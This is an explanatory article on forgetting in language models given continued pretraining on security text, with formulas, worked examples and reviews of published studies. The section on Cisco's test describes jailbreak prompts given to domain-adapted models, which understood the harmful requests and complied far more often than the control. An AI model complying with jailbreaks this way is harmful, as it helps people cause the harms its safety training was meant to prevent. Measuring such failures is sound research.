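# Continued pretraining on security text and the loss of harm detection outside the training data

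## The training stages, forgetting and harm detection

Developers usually make a cybersecurity language model by training a general language model further on text about computer security. Trend Micro, Cisco and the company Dream have described such models, built on open models from Meta and Alibaba. The extra training raises scores on many security tests. It may also make the model depend on statistical patterns in the new data, so that it stops recognising harms absent from that data.

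In an invented example, a general model reads two messages. One is an email asking the recipient to confirm a password on a page that imitates a bank's website. The other comes from a stranger who has written affectionately every day for three weeks and now needs money for a hospital bill. The model flags both as harmful. A company then trains the model on several hundred thousand vulnerability reports, followed by some questions and answers about security alerts, and shows it the same two messages. The model now flags the phishing email but treats the romance scam as ordinary conversation. No known experiment has produced exactly this result, though several have measured parts of it.

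### From general text to a security assistant

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers take a very large body of general text and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that, at each position, the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training maximises

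$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Pretraining requires no human labeling. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly and holds a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions unreliably.

In continued pretraining, the developer starts from the trained weights and keeps training with the same next-token objective, now on raw documents from one domain. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) also use this objective for their security models, but they first have another model rewrite the source documents as textbook chapters, paraphrases and short questions with answers. They therefore call the stage "mid-training".

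Instruction tuning uses pairs, a request $x$ and a desired answer $y$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as

$$\max \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The loss in supervised fine-tuning is nearly the same sum as in pretraining, except that only the answer's tokens count. This matters for harm detection because the answer can be a single word. If the training pairs consist of messages followed by "harmful" or "harmless", the training directly teaches the model how to label those messages, but not how to label kinds of message that appear in none of the pairs.

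Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA, which is a method for doing either kind of training rather than a further stage. It keeps an original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small addition $BA$, so the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ is 4,096 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 4,096, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins training unchanged, and subtracting $BA$ afterwards restores $W_0$.

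### What security corpora contain

*PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus assembled at Trend Micro that is a good example of the text used for continued pretraining on security. Its hand-collected part has 674,848 samples, of which 559,054 (83%) are vulnerability records, short entries about software flaws. These records average 175 tokens and make up about half of the tokens in this part. The rest comes from security companies' websites, news, books, Wikipedia, threat reports, malware descriptions and a public catalogue of attack techniques. The team also added 2.57 billion tokens of web text that a classifier had identified as security-related.

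Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues at Cisco (2025, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*) made Foundation-Sec-8B by continuing the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about 5.1 billion tokens. They got these tokens by filtering more than 4 TiB of crawled web content, aiming to keep only security documents. The MiST sources cover similar topics, with more operational material such as detection rules and scripts that imitate an attacker's steps.

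None of these inventories has a category for romance fraud, encouragement of self-harm or threats of violence. Some such text will be included, since security news sites write about scams, but it probably makes up a tiny share. Ordinary harmless conversation between people, which a detector must also recognize, is probably just as scarce.

Some developers use replay when training on security text, meaning they mix in earlier or general data to preserve old abilities. *RedSage* (2026) describes a security corpus with general educational text mixed in at a 30% ratio to avoid forgetting. Ovadia and colleagues added 50,000 general instruction examples. Results from a corpus without replay may not hold for one that includes it.

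### Knowing about a harm, detecting it, refusing to help

The model in the invented example failed to detect a romance scam, but it might still explain accurately how such scams work if asked directly. It might or might not refuse to write the scammer's messages. Knowledge, detection and refusal are separate abilities, and a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of another.

Experimental evidence supports separating harm detection from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activations of three chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the first token, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the second they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Harmful requests that the model accepted still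 grouped mostly with the other harmful requests at the first token.

They then asked the model whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the model's activations tended to change its answer from "no" to "yes", while adding the refusal direction left it at "no". *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports the same separation in a newer reasoning model, with the two directions close to perpendicular, although what the refusals depended on varied among the four models it compared. So a security model that refuses less after training has not necessarily become worse at recognising harm.

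Out-of-domain harms can also be confused with held-out attack families. An out-of-domain harm lies outside cybersecurity, like the romance scam. (Phishing is also fraud, but it counts as in-domain because it is common in security text.) A held-out attack family is a kind of cyberattack that researchers deliberately leave out of a detector's training data. For example, they might train the detector on phishing and ransomware and test it on attacks against databases. Failure on the database attacks would show that the detector generalises badly within security, but not that the model had once recognised romance scams and lost the ability.

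A detector can fail even on the kind of harm it was trained to detect when the examples come from a new source. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to classify messages as scam, clean or uncertain. It correctly classified 59% of test messages from the team's own collection and 39% of nearly 60,000 messages from a security company. Llama 3.1 70B, without this fine-tuning, scored about 60% on both. Forgetting is not the obvious explanation for BERT's drop, because nobody had shown that it could classify the company's messages before it was fine-tuned.

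### Measuring detection

The counts below are invented, and continue the example with a larger batch of messages.

| Messages | Number | Flagged before security training | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Romance scams | 100 | 80 | 30 |
| Harmless messages | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

Recall, the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, falls from 0.80 to 0.30 for romance scams and rises from 0.90 to 0.95 for phishing. The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, stays at 5% (50 out of 1,000).

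Recall means little without the false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Llama 3.1 8B came close to this in tests by Topcuoglu and colleagues. Given only an instruction to classify, it labelled 95.8% of scams as scams but only 2.6% of clean messages as clean. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of the Mistral model tuned specifically to catch fraud flagged 60.2% of harmless conversations.

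Both figures depend on the detector's threshold. If the detector gives each message a score, AUROC measures how well the scores separate harmful messages from harmless ones without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful message scores above a random harmless one. For example, if three harmful messages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. If training lowered every score by the same amount, recall at a fixed threshold could collapse while AUROC stayed the same. Lowering the threshold would then restore recall without teaching the model anything new.

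AUROC can also measure how well a classifier distinguishes one kind of harm from others. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports such values, from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate, for a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. All the test prompts were harmful, so these values don't measure how well the classifier separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Forgetting, and what there is to forget

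Forgetting is the score before training minus the score after it, on the same test:

$$F = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}.$$

In the table, forgetting on romance scams is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. On phishing it is −0.05, a small gain. Researchers call a large loss catastrophic forgetting, which *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) traces to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, names the loss of general abilities as the main risk of continued pretraining.

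Kassianik and colleagues tested Foundation-Sec-8B on MMLU, a broad exam that runs from the sciences to the humanities. It scored 0.593, compared with 0.617 for the original Llama model, a small loss of 2.4 points. But MMLU does not test whether a model can pick out a scam from a set of messages, so the result is weak evidence about harm detection either way.

Averages can also hide forgetting. Suppose the test in the table had contained 950 phishing emails and 50 romance scams, with the same recall on each. Overall recall would have risen from 0.895 to 0.918 even though the model lost most of its ability to spot romance scams. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* by counting the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. Even with this stricter count, they found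 only low to moderate forgetting in Qwen models after continued pretraining on code or mathematics. Those are not security models, but the result is a reason not to assume that forgetting in security models will be severe.

Training on questions and answers may cause more forgetting than the raw-text stage. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code and, separately, on about 110,000 programming questions with answers. When all weights were trained, the average score on three tests of common sense and school science was 0.545 after the raw code and 0.414 after the far smaller set of questions. Models trained with LoRA forgot less in both cases but also learned somewhat less. However, *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that with a lower learning rate (smaller steps during training), full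 training could match or beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting.

A model can only forget what it knew before further training, and Harmon and colleagues use this to calculate the most it can forget. If a model guesses at random when it does not know the answer, the maximum on a test with $k$ options is $(k a - 1)/(k - 1)$, where $a$ is its accuracy before further training. A model that sorts scams from harmless messages with 60% accuracy ($k = 2$) can therefore forget at most 0.20.

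Romance scams are already hard for models to detect. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-5 and two Llama models on 175,430 scam messages that users had posted on Reddit. The models did well on formulaic scams, such as fake postal notices and toll demands, but struggled with romance scams and messages supposedly sent to a wrong number. In *Scam Shield* (2025), a purpose-built detector reached a recall of 0.73 on romance scams, compared with more than 0.97 on finance, pet and loan scams. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues found that popular safety filters caught 0.0% of the romance-baiting dialogues they tested.

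These numbers are not directly comparable, because Lu and colleagues asked their models whether a text was a scam, whereas a safety filter gets no such hint. Still, anyone who tests only the finished security model and finds that it misses romance scams learns very little about forgetting, because the starting model may have missed them too.

### The claim as a chain

Stated in full, the claim has four links.

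1. Narrow training moves the weights. This much is true of any effective training, and the question is whether the weights that move are ones other abilities depend on. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, locate much of the forgetting in the output embeddings (the vectors with which a model scores each candidate for the next token) of tokens that the new text rarely contains.

2. The move damages the model's general knowledge of harm. A lower score on a general exam does not establish this. It takes a before-and-after comparison on harms outside security.

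3. Instruction tuning restores only the harms it contains. Yu and colleagues used their instruction data to restore the model's ability to follow instructions after continued pretraining. The published breakdown lists 496 examples of security tasks, such as explaining an alert or analysing a suspicious command, and 339 general conversations. No listed task consists of judging harm outside security. Whether general conversation is enough to bring that judgement back is an open question.

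4. Prompting does not bring back the rest. A user who tells the model to watch for romance fraud still gets the wrong answer, because the model keeps following the statistics of its training data. This is lock-in, and it is the most demanding part of the claim.

The links can fail separately, with different practical consequences. If the fourth fails, a better prompt restores the missing detection, so the problem is easy to fix. If the second fails and the third holds, the model retains its knowledge of romance scams but has learned to reserve the label "harmful" for security matters. The developer then needs broader instruction data rather than a different corpus. Telling these cases apart requires running the same harm tests at every stage on copies of one starting model that differ only in whether they received the security text.

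## How training on a narrow corpus overwrites earlier abilities

In continued pretraining, every weight update serves to lower one number, the next-token loss on the new text. It is the pretraining objective with the sign reversed, averaged over the $T$ tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. Most of the possible improvement therefore lies where the security text differs from what the model would have predicted.

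For a single context, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's score for a token $v$ is $p_v - q_v$, where $p_v$ is the model's probability for $v$ and $q_v$ is how often $v$ follows that context in the corpus. Each update raises the scores of tokens that appear more often in the corpus than the model predicted and lowers the rest. Suppose that after "The attacker asked the victim for", a general model gives "money" 0.50, "credentials" 0.30 and everything else 0.20, while the frequencies in the security corpus are 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. One gradient step of size 1 on the scores lowers "money" to 0.32 and raises "credentials" to 0.49. The loss stops falling only when the model's probabilities match those of the corpus.

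The same pressure applies to formats and topics. If half the tokens come from vulnerability records, the model learns their layout, including where the version number goes. Learning these patterns is not harmful in itself, since security articles do mention credentials more often than money.

Training on a narrow corpus causes problems in contexts that the corpus lacks. For example, with no affectionate messages from strangers in the corpus, training neither rewards nor penalises the model's responses to them. But the model processes those messages with the same weights that training updates, so its responses change as a side effect.

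### The cost of a weight change

How large the side effect is can be estimated with a Taylor expansion. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights before security training, $d$ the change that training makes, and $L_{\text{old}}$ the loss on something the model could already do, such as labelling romance scams. For small changes,

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta^* + d) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*) + g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d.$$

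The vector $g$ is the slope of the old loss at the starting point. The matrix $H$ (the Hessian) is the curvature of that loss, or how quickly the slope changes in each direction. If earlier training brought the old loss close to a minimum, $g$ is nearly zero and the damage is about $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top H d$.

Take a model with two weights, an old optimum at (0, 0), a new optimum at (1, 1) and $H = \text{diag}(10, 0.1)$. Moving all the way to the new optimum costs

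$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10 \times 1^2 + 0.1 \times 1^2) = 5.05,$$

and the first direction accounts for 5 of it. A move of the same length along the second direction alone, to (0, 1.41), would cost only 0.1. So knowing how far the weights moved isn't enough to know how much the model forgot.

In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) use the formula to derive an upper limit on forgetting, equal to half the largest curvature times the squared distance. In the example, the limit is ½ × 10 × 2 = 10, about twice the actual forgetting. They note that the limit gets looser as the number of weights grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any particular steep one. This is one reason a model with billions of weights can learn a new domain without losing everything else.

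A method called elastic weight consolidation exploits the difference between steep and flat directions. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a network on a new task by minimising

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta^* + d) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, d_i^2.$$

The first term is the loss on the new task. In the second term, $d_i$ is how far weight $i$ has moved from its value after the old task, $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters, and $F_i$ (the Fisher information) estimates the curvature of the old task's loss with respect to that weight. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly where the old task is more sensitive to changes in that weight.

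Suppose that in the two-weight example the new task's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}[(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2]$, which equals 1 at the start. With $\lambda = 1$ and $F$ equal to the true curvatures, training ends at about (0.09, 0.91). The new loss falls to 0.42, while the old loss rises by only 0.08. Equal penalties on both weights, strong enough to limit the old loss to the same rise, would leave the new loss at 0.76.

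Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network that learned to classify handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. Training on the second task without penalties made the network rapidly forget the first. Equal penalties on all weights preserved the first task better but prevented the network from learning the second well, while weighted penalties allowed both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the reduction in forgetting on similar digit tasks, though learning was slightly worse. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models, using a method intended to keep weight updates out of the high-curvature directions.

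The formula also works reasonably well as a rough upper limit for small language models. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned models of 60 million parameters on code and compared the actual rise in pretraining loss with the quadratic prediction. The prediction was usually too high, and it became less accurate as the fine-tuning learning rate or the amount of pretraining increased. Nobody appears to have run this comparison for harm detection in a security model.

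A further difficulty with harm detection is that the slope $g$ may not be zero. Pretraining minimises the average loss over a very wide range of text, so the loss on one small ability need not be at its own minimum. The term $g^\top d$ can then be positive or negative. Where it is negative, security training improves the old ability, which would be unsurprising for phishing. For romance scams, the theory doesn't determine the sign.

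Some evidence suggests that curvature matters for safety training in particular. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) reports lower curvature after training on SaferDialogues, a safety dataset, than after other safety tasks, and the model also forgot SaferDialogues less. In *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021), forgetting also varied significantly with the choice of new task, even from the same starting point. Measurements on models trained further on code or medical text are therefore only indirect evidence about security text.

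### Learning rate and re-warming

The learning rate sets the size of each step. The old loss rises with the square of the distance from the old optimum, so it is worth stopping before the new one. Halfway there, at (0.5, 0.5), the old loss has risen by 1.26, a quarter of its full increase, while the new loss has already fallen by three quarters of its full decrease.

Developers normally raise the learning rate at the start of pretraining and then lower it gradually, often to a tenth of its peak. They usually release open models at the end of this schedule, so anyone who wants to train one efficiently on a new corpus has to raise the rate again, which is called re-warming.

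In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of re-warming the learning rate. They pretrained a model of 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, then continued training it on either 300 billion tokens from a newer English collection or 200 billion tokens of German. Some runs kept the final pretraining learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, and others re-warmed it to a peak between $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ and $6 \times 10^{-4}$ before decaying it again.

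The runs that kept the learning rate low forgot least, but they learned the new text less well than the runs that re-warmed and decayed it. Among the re-warmed runs, a higher peak rate brought more learning and more forgetting, though the differences were small. The length of the warm-up hardly mattered after 50 billion tokens. Forgetting was worse when the new text was German, which was the larger change of data. Security text is mostly English, so it would be closer to the milder case, but a corpus full of short formulaic records is also much narrower than a general web collection. In a separate test, Ibrahim and colleagues trained the model on one domain at a time and got poor results, so they recommended training on a mixture of domains where possible.

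Developers can avoid re-warming the learning rate by resuming training from a copy of the model saved before the rate came down. *CoPeP* (2026) does this for models of protein sequences. A security company can do the same only if the model's original developer has released such a copy.

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a high learning rate can both reduce and increase forgetting. In the first stage of training, it tends to lead to flatter regions, where later changes do less damage. In the second, it moves the weights further from where they were. They separate the two effects in experiments on shuffled digits by training each task under either a "stable" regime, designed to find flat regions, or an ordinary "plastic" one. Forgetting was 4.77 with stable training followed by plastic training, 12.45 with the order reversed, and 19.37 when both stages were plastic. How much a model forgets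 therefore depends heavily on how it was trained before the security company received it.

Watts and colleagues found something similar in language models. Higher peak learning rates in pretraining reduced later forgetting, even where they made the original model slightly worse. Longer pretraining with the standard optimiser increased forgetting and left models more sensitive to fine-tuning. Recent open models have had very long pretraining, so results from older models may not apply to them.

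### More text and more passes

Biderman and colleagues published scores from several points in their training of Llama 2 7B on raw Python code. The table gives the results when all weights could change. The first row is the share of programming problems the model solved at the first attempt, and the second is its average score on the tests of common sense and school science.

| Tokens of code | 0.25bn | 1bn | 4bn | 8bn | 20bn |
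|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.152 | 0.172 | 0.218 | 0.258 | 0.263 |
| Common sense and science | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.599 | 0.583 | 0.545 |

The second score was flat between 0.25 and 1 billion tokens, but some forgetting had probably happened by then, since models trained on the same 0.25 billion tokens with LoRA still scored about 0.645. Between 8 and 20 billion tokens, the model gained half a point in programming and lost almost four points on the other tests. Foundation-Sec-8B's security corpus falls in the middle of the full range of 0.25 to 20 billion tokens, although its starting model was different.

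How much a model forgets also depends on the content of the text. After 20 billion tokens from mathematical web pages, the same model still scored 0.618 on common sense and science. Biderman and colleagues note that this collection is mostly English sentences. Security news and threat reports are probably closer to it than to Python code, while vulnerability records are harder to classify.

Current practice uses similar amounts of text. *Replay on Demand* (2026), a study of continued pretraining, describes runs of about 12 billion tokens with a peak learning rate of $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$. The learning rate stays constant until the loss on the new domain stops improving in a comparison run without replay, and then decays. This rule sets the length of training based only on the new domain, so the length would not change if an unrelated ability began to collapse.

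Repeated passes over a small dataset can do more damage than a single pass over a large one. Biderman and colleagues trained the same model for up to 16 passes on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. Its common-sense and science score fell from 0.595 after one pass to 0.512 after four, 0.446 after eight and 0.414 after 16. One pass over the questions did about as much harm as 4 billion tokens of raw code. The comparison is imperfect because the learning-rate search favoured a rate for the questions five times the one used for raw code.

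A broader instruction set seems to protect against this. When the team used a mix of conversations, science, mathematics and code, full training still scored 0.660 after two passes and 0.621 after six. This matters for security models because their instruction sets are often so small and narrow that developers may be tempted to train on them many times.

### Full training and LoRA

LoRA restricts $d$ in the formula to a small set of directions. Biderman and colleagues found that the changes full training made to the weight matrices had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than a typical LoRA setting allows. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the LoRA model with rank 256 scored 0.617 on common sense and science, while the fully trained model scored 0.545.

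LoRA forgets less partly because it learns less. The LoRA model scored 0.224 in programming, about what full training reached after 4 billion tokens. At that level of skill, the gap in the old abilities shrinks to 0.617 for LoRA against 0.599 for full training. In mathematics, the two methods forgot about as much as each other for the same amount of learning over much of the range, and full training then learned considerably more without extra forgetting.

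LoRA does not guarantee small changes either, because the few weights it trains can change a lot. In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) used LoRA to train a model on Chinese text, with about 4.2 million trainable parameters, 0.062% of the model. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, 29% of the model's replies to Chinese prompts were in Chinese. At ten times that rate, 91% were, more than after training all the weights at the lower rate. The model trained with LoRA at the higher rate also produced more toxic text than the one with all its weights trained.

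### Predicting forgetting from scale

Studies differ on whether larger models forget more. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites work from 2023 in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forgot slightly less, and they suggest that current training pipelines avoid much of the severe forgetting seen in older studies. The studies used different data and different training stages, so their results may not conflict.

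Others have tried to fit scaling laws, formulas that predict a loss from quantities such as model size and number of training tokens. *Beyond Static Models* lists one for continued pretraining on domains such as code, mathematics and law, and another for finding the best ratio of general to domain text. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) applies the approach to fine-tuning. Such laws can help a developer choose a training budget. But the average loss over general text would barely change if the model lost the ability to spot romance scams, because so few of them appear in that text.

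### A chat model after a billion tokens of Chinese

Li and Lee started with Llama-2-7b-chat, an aligned model that Meta had already trained to be helpful and avoid harm, using instruction tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's preferences between answers). They continued its pretraining on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from websites and news pages, at a constant learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. With batches of 4 million tokens, one pass over this text takes only about 250 weight updates.

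The table compares the original base model, the chat model, and the chat model after training on the Chinese text. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences that had already occurred, counted across the prompt and reply together.

| | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in Chinese to Chinese prompts | 79.5% | 1.0% | 83.5% |
| Repetition, Chinese prompts | 0.796 | 0.103 | 0.552 |
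| Toxicity, Chinese prompts | 24.80 | 0.22 | 5.74 |
| Toxicity, English prompts | 20.30 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Truthfulness, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| MMLU exam | 46.5 | 46.6 | 49.1 |

Continued pretraining left general knowledge largely intact but changed the behaviour that chat training had added. The MMLU score rose, while scores on two tests of English common sense and science fell by 1.0 and 1.6 points. On every row except MMLU, the retrained model moved from the chat model towards the base model, though by very different amounts. This suggests that continued pretraining undid some of the chat training.

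The damage was also uneven. Toxicity rose sharply for Chinese prompts, which resembled the new text, but stayed near zero for English ones. This conflicts with a simple version of the claim about security models, that training damages whatever lies *outside* the new domain. However, English truthfulness fell by 4.4 points even though little of the new text related to it.

The Chinese toxicity figures need careful interpretation because Li and Lee translated the replies into English with Google Translate before an automatic classifier judged them. The original chat model had also answered nearly all Chinese prompts in English, so toxicity and reply language changed together.

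Freezing parts of the model only partly prevented the losses. Freezing the first ten layers raised Chinese toxicity to 7.12, while freezing the attention modules lowered it to 3.15. The method that altered the model least, which only rescales some internal activations, kept toxicity at 0.17 at the lower learning rate, largely because the model barely changed. Only 1.1% of its replies to Chinese prompts were in Chinese.

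None of these tests required the model to judge whether somebody else's message was harmful. The experiment shows that training on a modest amount of raw text can weaken safety behaviour while leaving exam scores intact, but it does not show a loss of harm detection.

### Cisco's test of three domain models

In an undated blog post, Cisco reports a test of AdaptLLM, a set of models released by Microsoft researchers and adapted to medicine, finance and law. Cisco gave each model, and a Llama 2 7B control, 250 queries from a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It scored every reply from 0 to 4 for how well the model understood the query, how far it complied and how harmful the result was.

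The control's compliance score averaged 0.54, and the three adapted models' averages were between 1.66 and 1.73. Four of the control's 250 replies (1.6%) had a harmfulness score above 1, compared with 66 to 69 (26.4% to 27.6%) for each adapted model. Cisco wrote in its headline that the adapted models were "over 22 times more likely" to produce a harmful response, but 22 is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the percentages is about 17.

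This is a before-and-after comparison only if the tested models were trained from the control, and Cisco's account is confusing on this point. It calls the control the "original foundation model" and quotes a description of training that started from LLaMA-7B. That description fits the main models in Cheng et al. (2024), *Adapting Large Language Models via Reading Comprehension*, which were trained from the first-generation LLaMA. But Cisco tested the chat versions, which were trained from LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, according to the page for AdaptLLM's *medicine-chat*. The control gave only four harmful replies to 250 jailbreaks, so it was almost certainly the chat model too. If so, Cisco made a fair comparison between a model and versions of it that had been trained further.

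Comparing *medicine-chat* with Llama 2 Chat can't isolate the effect of domain text. Cheng et al. converted the raw documents into reading-comprehension exercises, and AdaptLLM lists three general instruction datasets among the training data for *medicine-chat*. Those datasets alone could have weakened the model's refusals if they contained many examples of compliance and few of refusal. Separating the causes would require training another copy of Llama 2 Chat only on the general instructions.

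The medical model's general knowledge looks intact. AdaptLLM reports 49.98 on MMLU and 53.75 on a school science test, while Li and Lee measured 46.6 and 53.6 for the original chat model. The scores come from separate evaluations, but the collapse in refusals does not show up in them. Understanding scores in Cisco's test were also nearly the same, at 3.93 for the control and about 3.8 for the adapted models. The adapted models mostly understood what the user wanted and complied anyway. Cisco did not ask them whether the requests were harmful, so it is unclear whether they recognised the harm.

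### Lock-in and training loss

Forgetting counts as lock-in only if the errors persist when the prompt calls for something different. To measure lock-in, a researcher can give the original model and the security model the same explicit instruction, such as to look for romance fraud, with a definition and a few examples.

Suppose the original model reaches a recall of 0.85 on romance scams with the instruction, and the security model reaches 0.30 without it. If the instruction raises the security model's recall to 0.83 at the same false positive rate, a prompt can restore what the model lost. If recall rises only to 0.35, the prompt can't fix the remaining gap of 0.50. The researcher would then have to check whether the misses follow patterns in the training data. For instance, if nearly all the harmful examples in that data contained a link, adding an irrelevant link to a romance scam should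 make the model flag it. Without such a pattern, the model may have become worse at the task in general.

By this standard, Li and Lee did not show lock-in. Users who write in Chinese usually want a Chinese reply, and Li and Lee did not report asking the retrained model to answer Chinese prompts in English. The model's repetition doesn't fit lock-in either, because it did not reproduce the statistics of the training text. Only 14% of four-token sequences in that text were repeats, compared with 55% in the model's replies to Chinese prompts.

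A low training loss is no evidence of lock-in, because it measures only how well the model predicts the new text. In the two-weight example, suppose that the new task depended on the second weight alone. The points (0, 1) and (1, 1) would then both have a new-task loss of zero, but the old-task loss would rise by 0.05 at the first and 5.05 at the second. Watts and colleagues found a similar difference in real models. They pretrained two 60-million-parameter models with different optimisers and fine-tuned both on code until they reached the same loss. The loss on general text rose by about 0.1 in one model and 0.5 in the other. The loss on general text can reveal forgetting, but neither loss tests for lock-in, which would require giving the model an instruction that conflicts with its training data.

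## What models trained on security data have been measured to lose

At least six research teams have published results from continuing a language model's pretraining on security text. Most of those that tested general ability found small losses on exams in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. None of the evaluations described below tests whether a model can judge if a message or request outside security is harmful, which is the ability the claim is about. Researchers who fine-tuned models on security instructions found much larger changes, but in refusal and resistance to attack rather than in harm detection.

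### General ability after continued pretraining

In *CySecBERT*, Bayer, Kuehn and colleagues (2022) continued training BERT on security blogs, research papers, vulnerability descriptions and tweets. In *Less Data, More Security*, Salahuddin, Hussain and colleagues (2025) continued training three much larger models on a smaller corpus of standards, papers and books. The table lists their results alongside those for Foundation-Sec-8B, Primus, RedSage and MiST.

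The table gives percentage scores before and after training. Where possible, the security test is CTIBench-RCM, in which a model reads a vulnerability report and identifies the type of software weakness behind it from more than 900 types. The general test is MMLU unless the table names another.

| Model | Starting model | Training text (tokens) | General data mixed in | Security test | General test |
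|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CySecBERT | BERT | 0.53bn | none | 87.8 → 88.8 (recognising security tweets, F1) | 60.1 → 54.7 (SuperGLUE) |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1bn | none mentioned | 63.0 → 72.0 | 61.7 → 59.3 |
| Primus | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.8bn | some, amount unknown | 59.1 → 67.8 | 67.6 → 66.3 |
| 70B model of Salahuddin and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.12bn | none mentioned | 70.5 → 71.8 (threat-intelligence questions) | not tested |
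| RedSage | Qwen3-8B-Base | 11.7bn web, 0.85bn curated | 30% replay in the web text | 63.5 → 78.4 | 78.7 → 77.8 |
| MiST-32B | Qwen3-32B | about 1.2bn | 50,000 instruction examples | 65.9 → 76.3 | 81.6 → 82.1 |

The teams used different prompts and scoring, so scores can be compared reliably only within a row. The MiST figures also include the effects of later instruction tuning, while the other large models were tested right after continued pretraining.

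CySecBERT lost the most. Bayer and colleagues trained it without replay, relying on a smaller corpus than BERT's original one and a learning rate a fifth as high to limit forgetting. They judged the drop on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, too small to count as catastrophic forgetting. But on COPA, where the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects, accuracy fell from 60.6% to 48.6%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. On another task, the score rose from 37.0% to 55.5%. The table gives the published totals, which don't match the plain averages of the eight scores, 56.2% and 55.1%. Researchers normally fine-tune BERT on each of these tasks before testing it, so a lower score may mean that the security model learned the task less well, rather than that it forgot something it could already do.

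Salahuddin and colleagues planned to run SuperGLUE on their models but lacked the computing resources. They write that their low learning rate and small number of passes "successfully prevented catastrophic forgetting", but they did not measure this. The 118.8 million tokens they highlight apply only to the 70B model. The 14B model received 50 million tokens and the 8B model one million, about a five-thousandth of the Foundation-Sec-8B corpus. A model trained on so little text may have forgotten nothing because it barely changed.

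The models' largest security gain probably came from handling the answer format better, not from learning more about security. The 70B model rose from 50.8% to 86.4% on SecEval, where questions can have several right answers, but gained only about one point on the other two security exams. Before training, it had scored far below the 8B model on SecEval, which suggests that it was mishandling the format.

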